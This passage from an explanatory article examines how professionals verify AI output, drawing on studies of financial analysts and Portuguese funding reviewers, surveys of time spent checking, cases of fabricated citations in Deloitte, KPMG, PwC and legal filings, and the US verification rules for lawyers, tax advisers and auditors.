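An accountant can check bookkeeping entries one at a time, but forecasting requires weighing many facts against each other. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studies brokerage analysts, who write reports on listed companies and forecast their earnings. In December 2023, the data provider FactSet launched Mercury, an AI platform that answers questions from FactSet's databases and draws charts. The paper compares reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the launch. A revised version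 covers reports by 413 analyst teams on 2,443 companies.

After the launch, reports that cited FactSet drew on about 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods, relative to the earlier averages. Analysts were also more likely to publish within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

But their forecasts became less accurate than those of other analysts covering the same company, by 0.157 standard deviations. If those analysts' errors had a standard deviation of 10 cents per share, the difference would be about 1.6 cents. The first version of the paper reported a much larger effect, a 59% increase in forecast errors, using a different measure and method. Accuracy fell in both versions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

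Xue and colleagues think Mercury supplied information faster than busy analysts could verify and combine it. Forecast accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. The individual facts in the reports still predicted earnings as well as before. When the researchers gave those facts to a standard machine-learning model, along with company data and recent forecasts, the model's accuracy didn't fall. They acknowledge that the model may have benefited from information that analysts didn't have yet.

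They also argue that rushed review was not the cause, because accuracy fell no more in reports published soon after an announcement than in later ones. This is a weak test, since an analyst who publishes two weeks later may still have spent only a few minutes checking the AI's material.

The data don't show who used Mercury. An analyst can cite FactSet without using its AI, and one who doesn't cite it may use another AI tool. Reports that cited other data providers showed no similar change, which makes an industry-wide trend a less likely explanation.

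The study gives reviewers reason not to treat a larger number of sources as better support. One junior analyst told the researchers that FactSet's AI gave answers backed by evidence, so the problem was probably not a lack of sources. A tax memo that cites twelve conflicting authorities can take longer to assess than one that cites three, even if every link works.

### Letting software clear the routine checks

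Software can also reduce the number of items that a person checks. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes how Portugal did this with about 80,000 claims for energy-saving home improvements. Each claim came with around eleven documents, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items.

The system uses GPT-4o to extract details such as the buyer's name and the amount from each invoice. Software then compares them with the application form. If they match, it marks the item "No Verification Needed". If they differ, for example because one amount is €1,254 and the other €1,323, it flags the item for the reviewer to check.

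Marques and colleagues tested the system on 200 samples, spread evenly across the types of home improvement. Reviewers could skip about 76% of the manual checks, and 88% of the AI's outputs were accurate. They report that most of the errors were minor or easy to spot, and that the system rarely cleared an item wrongly. In actual use, reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1%.

Productivity probably rose much less than the 76% might suggest, because the skipped checks were the quick ones. Comparing two names takes seconds, while sorting out a missing document can take much longer. People also had to read the roughly 10% of documents in formats that the system couldn't process.

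As with the invoices marked green, this saving comes from removing checks, so its value depends on how often the cleared items are wrong. With 80 items per claim, the system would clear about 61. If one cleared item in a thousand were wrong, and errors occurred independently, about 6% of claims would contain an error that nobody had looked for. Such errors were reportedly rare, but the published results don't establish whether they were as rare as one in a thousand.

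After the system was introduced, the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. However, people seldom appeal against a mistake in their favour, so the appeal rate misses most claims that were wrongly approved. The comparison also has no control group, and reviewers may simply have improved with practice.

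Another result from the same project is harder to interpret. In a programme for companies expanding abroad, reviewers summarise applications of more than 50 pages. The researchers compared the AI's summaries with the reviewers' own, using a similarity score on which 1 is the closest match. The score averaged 0.77 for 50 past applications reviewed without AI and 0.99 for 11 reviewed with it. Marques and colleagues see this as greater consistency, but it also means that the reviewers changed almost nothing in the AI's drafts. The drafts may have been excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped questioning them.

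Some experienced reviewers of the home-improvement claims estimated that the system saved up to 40% of their time. Other reviewers lost confidence in it after seeing errors, mostly minor mistakes or false flags.

### What the surveys counted as checking

The most widely quoted figures on checking time come from surveys by software companies. IDC, a market research firm, interviewed 2,275 senior finance staff by telephone in February 2026 for Sage, which sells accounting software. Sage's press release, *Finance Leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026), reports that 48% spent at least 15 hours a week on verification and 19% at least 30 hours.

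IDC's own account, *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (Permenter and Bindels, 2026), is more cautious. It says the question covered time spent checking, validating or reconfirming outputs from "AI or automated systems", so some respondents may have counted time spent checking ordinary accounting software. That would help explain why nearly half reported 15 hours or more when, according to the press release, 62% of the organisations still ran their finance work manually or by fixed rules.

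Some respondents may also have reported their own time and others their whole team's. Fifteen hours a week is a lot for one finance director but little for a department of ten. Given the 48% and 19%, the average of 12.9 hours means that the other half of respondents averaged less than six. This wide spread could reflect real differences between companies or different interpretations of the question.

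In a second question, respondents estimated what share of the time saved by AI went on reconstructing how it had reached its outputs. The average was about 26%, calculated from the midpoints of the answer bands. In its press release, Sage turned this share of time into a share of people, reporting that 26% of finance leaders said explaining AI outputs consumes the expected gains.

*Beyond Productivity*, from the finance and human resources software company Workday, reports a November 2025 online survey of 3,200 people, half of them managers at director level or above. All worked for companies with at least $100 million in revenue and used AI or encountered it daily. Respondents reported how much time they personally saved with AI and how much they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting low-quality AI output they had received from others. The total time spent on this rework was 37% of the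 total time saved.

The 37% therefore leaves out the time people spend checking their own AI drafts and any time spent confirming that a good draft is right. Yet Workday's *The Copy/Paste Economy* (2026) later described the figure as roughly 40% of the expected savings being spent on "reviewing, fixing, and reworking AI outputs". The survey also had no baseline. Managers corrected poor drafts long before AI, and without it they would have spent some of those hours fixing human mistakes.

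Despite these problems, Workday's question matters for firms with several layers of review, because the person who saves time by drafting with AI is often not the person who has to fix the draft. A preparer's timesheet could show a large saving even though the manager spends more time on review.

Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* compares these results with other surveys, including one by the document software company Foxit that found almost no net time saving. The last two percentages below are calculated from the time Foxit's respondents said they saved and the time they said they spent validating AI output.

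| Survey | Time spent on | As a share of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Sage and IDC | Reconstructing how AI reached its outputs | 26% |
| Workday | Correcting poor AI output from other people | 37% |
| Foxit, executives | Validating AI output | 94% |
| Foxit, other users | Validating AI output | 106% |

The range from 26% to 106% is wide partly because the surveys asked about different activities. The figures also depend on what respondents meant by "time saved". If respondents had already subtracted checking time before answering, that time would be counted twice.

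All these figures are people's own estimates, and none of the surveys compared them with timesheets or software records. People's accounts of their checking can be misleading, as shown by the gap between surveys and click records described earlier. The surveys also didn't measure what share of errors people caught, so a company that reports 15 hours of checking might be thorough or just inefficient.

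Sage uses the results to promote AI that shows its reasoning. Its web page *The emerging economics of AI in finance* attributes the 30 hours to "generic AI", although the published question did not distinguish between generic and specialised tools. Of the finance leaders surveyed, 71% said they would veto a 99% accurate system that provided no record of its reasoning. This shows that they want explanations, but not that explanations would shorten their reviews.

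In IDC's interviews, finance leaders asked for practical aids, such as links from figures to their sources, lists of assumptions and flagged exceptions. The links are similar to the source passages that did well in experiments.

### Separating the explanation from the AI

None of these studies or surveys isolates the effect of the explanation. The accountants' confidence scores and FactSet's sourced answers came with AI that also did some of the work, so any time saved may come from faster drafting rather than easier checking. The published survey results don't compare checking times for tools with and without sources.

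A firm could make that comparison by giving all its reviewers the same AI drafts but showing source passages to only half of them. Review times would be easy to record, but detection rates would be much harder to measure. Suppose the passages raised the detection rate from 60% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the firm would need about 80 wrong drafts in each group. If 5% of drafts were wrong, each group would need around 1,600 drafts, and someone would have to check every one thoroughly to learn which were wrong.

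Planting known errors would reduce the number to about 80 drafts per group. The firm would have to remove the errors before anything reached a client, and reviewers who knew about the test might check more carefully than usual.

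## Published failures and the duty to check

A firm that never tests its reviewers may first hear of an AI error from an outsider. In 2025 and 2026, several of the largest consulting firms first heard of such errors from outsiders, after publishing reports that cited sources that did not exist or did not support the text.

### Deloitte in Australia and Canada

In July 2025, the Australian government published a 237-page Deloitte report on welfare compliance, which had cost $290,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the media that it was "full of fabricated references", according to Fortune (2025). The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

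The government department said that Deloitte had "confirmed some footnotes and references were incorrect". Deloitte gave a partial refund and issued a revised version of the report, in which it disclosed using Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models, to help produce the report. The AI very probably invented the references, but that is an inference from the kind of error.

The second case came to light in November. The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, examined a 526-page health-care report that the Canadian province had bought from Deloitte for nearly $1.6 million. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the outlet found that some conclusions about cost-effectiveness drew on made-up papers and that the report credited real researchers with work they had not done. Gail Tomblin Murphy,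 a nursing professor named as an author of one paper, said the paper did not exist and she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

Deloitte Canada admitted less, saying that it was making a few citation corrections and that AI had not written the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". If that is accurate, staff may have written some of the text first and then asked AI for sources to support it. Writers who work this way may never have seen the sources they cite, as they would have if they had started from them, and the AI can make up a source.

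In both countries, Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, but then the findings never depended on those references, and a reviewer could not have tested the findings by following them. Deloitte's claim is also hard to reconcile with the Independent's account of the cost-effectiveness conclusions, which would need other support if the claim were true.

### KPMG's withdrawn report

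In October 2025, KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks with limited supervision), with short case studies of companies and public bodies around the world. In June 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, published an investigation of the report called *Chasing the Hallucinations*. It found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 pointed to a real source but had a paraphrased title or invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

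GPTZero also judged whether the sources it could trace supported KPMG's claims. The table combines its two sets of verdicts.

| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5 citations) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubtful (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated at least in part (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 flawed ones. The numbers are too small to show a real difference, but a reviewer who checked only the citations' accuracy would have learned little about the claims. For example, the citation for the Swiss bank UBS correctly names a real article, but according to GPTZero, the article doesn't describe agentic AI. The "agents" mentioned in the source for KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, are human. The source for a Japanese railway's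 AI agents appears to be a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. GPTZero marked one source down partly on the grounds that a human researcher would not have chosen such a poor source. It failed another because the footnote seemed to come two paragraphs too late, which could be a layout mistake.

The organisations themselves provided better evidence. In comments to the Financial Times, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, UBS and Britain's National Health Service disputed KPMG's account of how they used AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation.

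How the errors arose is less certain. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool produced the case studies and that nobody at KPMG checked them. But GPTZero sells a checking tool, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

### PwC and Accenture

The next investigation in the series, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* on PwC, came out in July and covered four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. Only four citations met GPTZero's definition of an AI fabrication. More often, the source existed but did not support the text. This fault is also more common than fabrication in tests of AI citations.

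One report put the number of public charging points for electric vehicles in China at 13 million, citing the International Energy Agency, but GPTZero found 3.58 million in the cited publication. Another report, *Transforming Governance*, named four governments as users of a PwC product called Citizen Pulse. None of the cited pages supports this, and two are just the home pages of government portals. PwC Australia seems to have run surveys under the same name, so the error may be a mix-up rather than a fabrication.

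One web address in the reports contains a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. This is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find that source, but it doesn't show who wrote the text. GPTZero's detector also gave *Transforming Governance* an 84% chance of being entirely AI-generated, though that score is only an estimate. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *GPTZero Flags Fabricated Citations in PwC Middle East Reports* repeats the figure.

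PwC Middle East told the Financial Times that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to International Accounting Bulletin. PwC did not concede in that statement that the claims were false or that AI had written them.

In November 2026, the Financial Times reported similar problems in a paper about AI that Accenture co-wrote. Sina's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, lists false citations, misattributed studies and case studies that apparently do not exist. Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026) reports up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies. These accusations are weaker evidence than Deloitte's admissions or the denials from the organisations in KPMG's report.

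### A law firm that had a policy

Courts find invented sources more readily, because an opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every case. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which a federal court in Mississippi decided in June 2026, the law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, as Williams (2026) reports in *From Process to Evidence*. One of its lawyers filed documents containing hallucinations anyway, and had to attend training courses on AI tools.

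Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, notes that one database now lists more than 2,293 incidents of this kind. The total is high partly because lawyers and litigants use AI much more than they used to. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints that Williams cites, the share of text that a detector attributed to AI rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The number of incidents could therefore have grown a great deal even if people had become more careful.

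### What can be inferred from a published citation

All these documents had citations and got through whatever review came before publication or filing. A citation therefore doesn't prove that anyone has checked it, and a partner can't assume that the preparer of a well-referenced draft has read the references.

The cases don't show where the reviews failed. Perhaps nobody looked up the sources, or somebody did and was satisfied by a familiar publisher and a plausible title. Someone may also have added the citations after the last review. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and an AI-generated explanation would help mainly if reviewers were willing to check the sources but found it too slow.

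Slow checking may have contributed to the failure at KPMG. The report's endnotes gave no web addresses, and GPTZero says matching such notes to their sources can take "extensive detective work". But even at five minutes each, checking all 45 would have taken less than four hours, which is not much for a global study. A reviewer's weak incentive to check seems at least as likely a cause. The case also provides little evidence about source passages, because the report gave readers none.

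The cases also can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody reports on a consultancy paper with sound references, and GPTZero's automated search picks out reports that look suspicious. To estimate a rate, researchers have to examine both good and bad documents. A study in *The Lancet*, described by Raconteur, did this for biomedical papers and found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000, or about 0.6%. Raconteur also mentions GPTZero's finding that 16 of the 27 citations in an EY Canada report were to non-existent sources, but one report can't be used to estimate the rate in EY's other reports.

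The true error rate in advisory work could be higher or lower than the headlines suggest. The KPMG, PwC and Accenture papers were published research, which firms may review less strictly than advice that a partner signs. But anyone can check a public report, while a confidential tax memo may have no reader outside the firm who can find an error.

### What the rules require of lawyers

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is the national starting point for US lawyers' ethical duties when using generative AI. Under the opinion, as quoted by Williams, the appropriate amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". A lawyer may check less when earlier testing of the tool has provided a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

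Under this opinion, a lawyer who has tested a tool on similar work may reasonably spend less time checking each claim if the tool shows the relevant passage. The testing justifies the shorter check, so a lawyer who has never tested the tool cannot check less just because its answers have links.

New York's courts adopted a more specific policy in 2026, with a model rule that individual judges may apply. Under it, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must "carefully review" the document and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. A signature certifies that the review took place, and the court can impose sanctions if there was no review.

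Links are most useful for the second of these duties. A link that opens the case in an established legal database shows that the case exists, and the database is independent of the AI. A written reason from the same AI could not reasonably count as an independent check. The first duty is broader because a careful review also includes checking whether the case supports the argument and whether the draft omits a case that defeats it.

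### What they require of tax advisers and auditors

US tax advisers work under Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who practise before the tax authority. In broad terms, it requires diligence and allows an adviser to rely on another person's work when that is reasonable. The tax authority is more concrete in its alert on AI, described in the first section, where it tells practitioners to read the cases and relate the law to the client's facts.

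O'Bannon (2026), in *Opacity, Not Billing, Is the Real AI Risk Under Circular 230*, argues that the main danger is general-purpose AI that doesn't reliably show which statute, regulation or decision an answer rests on. Linking answers to sources reduces that problem because the adviser then knows which authority to read. But the adviser still has to read it and compare it with the client's facts, as the law-school memo showed.

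The tax standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants directly address reliance on tools and leave the accountant responsible for the work, however good the tool is. A log of the sources a tool retrieved may help the accountant show that relying on it was reasonable, but a person has to exercise professional judgment about the advice.

Auditors must justify their conclusions and keep evidence of how they reached them, and reviewers assess both under *AS 1201*, the US supervision standard. Links to sources make it quicker to trace a figure and easier to record where it came from. But they aren't evidence that a member of staff opened the source, so a file full of AI-generated references could make the work look more thorough than it was.

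In the UK audit regulator's example of the board minutes, source links save the auditor almost no time, because the auditor still has to read the minutes to find out what the summary omits. The table shows how much a source-linked answer could shorten each of these checks.

| Required check | Where it comes from | Could a source-linked answer shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that cited cases are real | New York's model rule | Yes, if the link opens an independent database |
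| Read the cases | US tax alert | It removes the search but leaves the reading |
| Relate the law to the client's facts | US tax alert | Very little, unless it also links to the client's documents |
| Evaluate whether results support the conclusion | *AS 1201* | Partly, when the conclusion follows from a traceable record |
| Confirm that a summary is complete | UK audit guidance | No, because the auditor has to read the original |
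| Show that staff did the work | *AS 1201* | No, it only helps to document the sources |

Firms' own policies also rely on people. Gaetano (2026), in *False info, real problems*, writes that accountants tend to treat hallucinations as a problem of governance first and technology second, and consider human review essential. But as *Withers* shows, a policy of human review works only as well as the review people actually do.

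### How much checking is enough?

Williams argues that the rules require verification without any evidence about how much is enough. To decide how carefully to check a draft, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at that kind of task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Studies have measured failure rates for a few tools at particular times, but hardly anyone has measured the seriousness of failures in legal work or how likely reviewers are to notice them.

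Without this evidence, Williams says, institutions fall back on issuing policies, requiring training, running small private pilots and asking people to certify that a review took place. These procedures are easy to audit, but a certificate doesn't show whether the review could have found the errors. In *Withers*, the policy required verification but didn't specify how much that tool and task needed. This criticism is fair in general, though it may be too generous to the lawyer in that case, who didn't need an error rate to know that a cited case should exist.

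The argument is stronger for omissions, because nothing in a draft points to an authority it fails to mention. Williams concludes that reviewing the output can't satisfy the duty even in principle, and that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. This is slightly overstated, since an experienced reviewer may remember the missing case, and the PaperTrail system described earlier lists source claims that an answer has left out. But neither is dependable, and a lawyer can't tell from a rule that requires only "careful review" whether to repeat the research.

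Professional judgment has to determine how much to check AI output. No standard fixes how many minutes a manager must spend on a junior's memo, because the right answer depends on the client, the sum at stake and the junior. A fixed rule for AI would also go out of date quickly, which is why the New York City Bar Association keeps its guidance general. Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification too burdensome: decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts that are easy to verify, check everything in full, or check what can be checked and accept the remaining risk.

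Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. How many errors a given check lets through is a factual question that judgment can't settle, but users need judgment to decide how many are tolerable in an exploratory memo or a filed brief. Williams accepts that users would have to set such thresholds themselves. A manager's judgment about a junior also rests on evidence from months of correcting that junior's work, whereas a reviewer who rarely finds out which AI drafts were wrong has much less evidence.

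Opinion 512's "reasonable basis" shows how much evidence judgment might need. Suppose a lawyer tests a tool on *n* drafts and finds no errors. If the tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct drafts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).*

The last column assumes the tester notices only 60% of wrong drafts, close to the rate at which reviewers caught general mistakes in the Chinese financial documents described earlier.

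| Drafts tested without finding an error | Highest plausible error rate, if the tester catches every error | If the tester catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 43% |
| 20 | 14% | 23% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% |

A few successful trials therefore do little to justify skipping checks. In the earlier worked example, where a missed error costs the firm 500 units, checking with source passages is worthwhile whenever more than about 3.5% of drafts are wrong. Twenty clean drafts would not be nearly enough to justify skipping that check. A hundred would be enough, but only if the tester had missed no errors, and the firm would have to test again if it changed the tool or used it for a different kind of work.

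Williams doubts that such statistics apply, because each generated document is unique and a verdict on one doesn't apply to the next. Yet Williams also asks for failure rates by task, which would require treating similar documents as a sample. Firms can reasonably do this for repetitive work, such as standard deduction memos. It is less useful for a one-off restructuring, where there may be no earlier drafts similar enough to include in the sample.

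Electronic discovery, in which software searches a fixed set of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit, shows that the profession can accept measured evidence. People label a sample, the parties calculate what share of the relevant documents the software found, and courts have accepted the results for more than a decade. Williams points out that this works because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. Most advice lacks at least one of these features. For example, a client needs their own memo to be correct, even if only 3% of the firm's memos are wrong.
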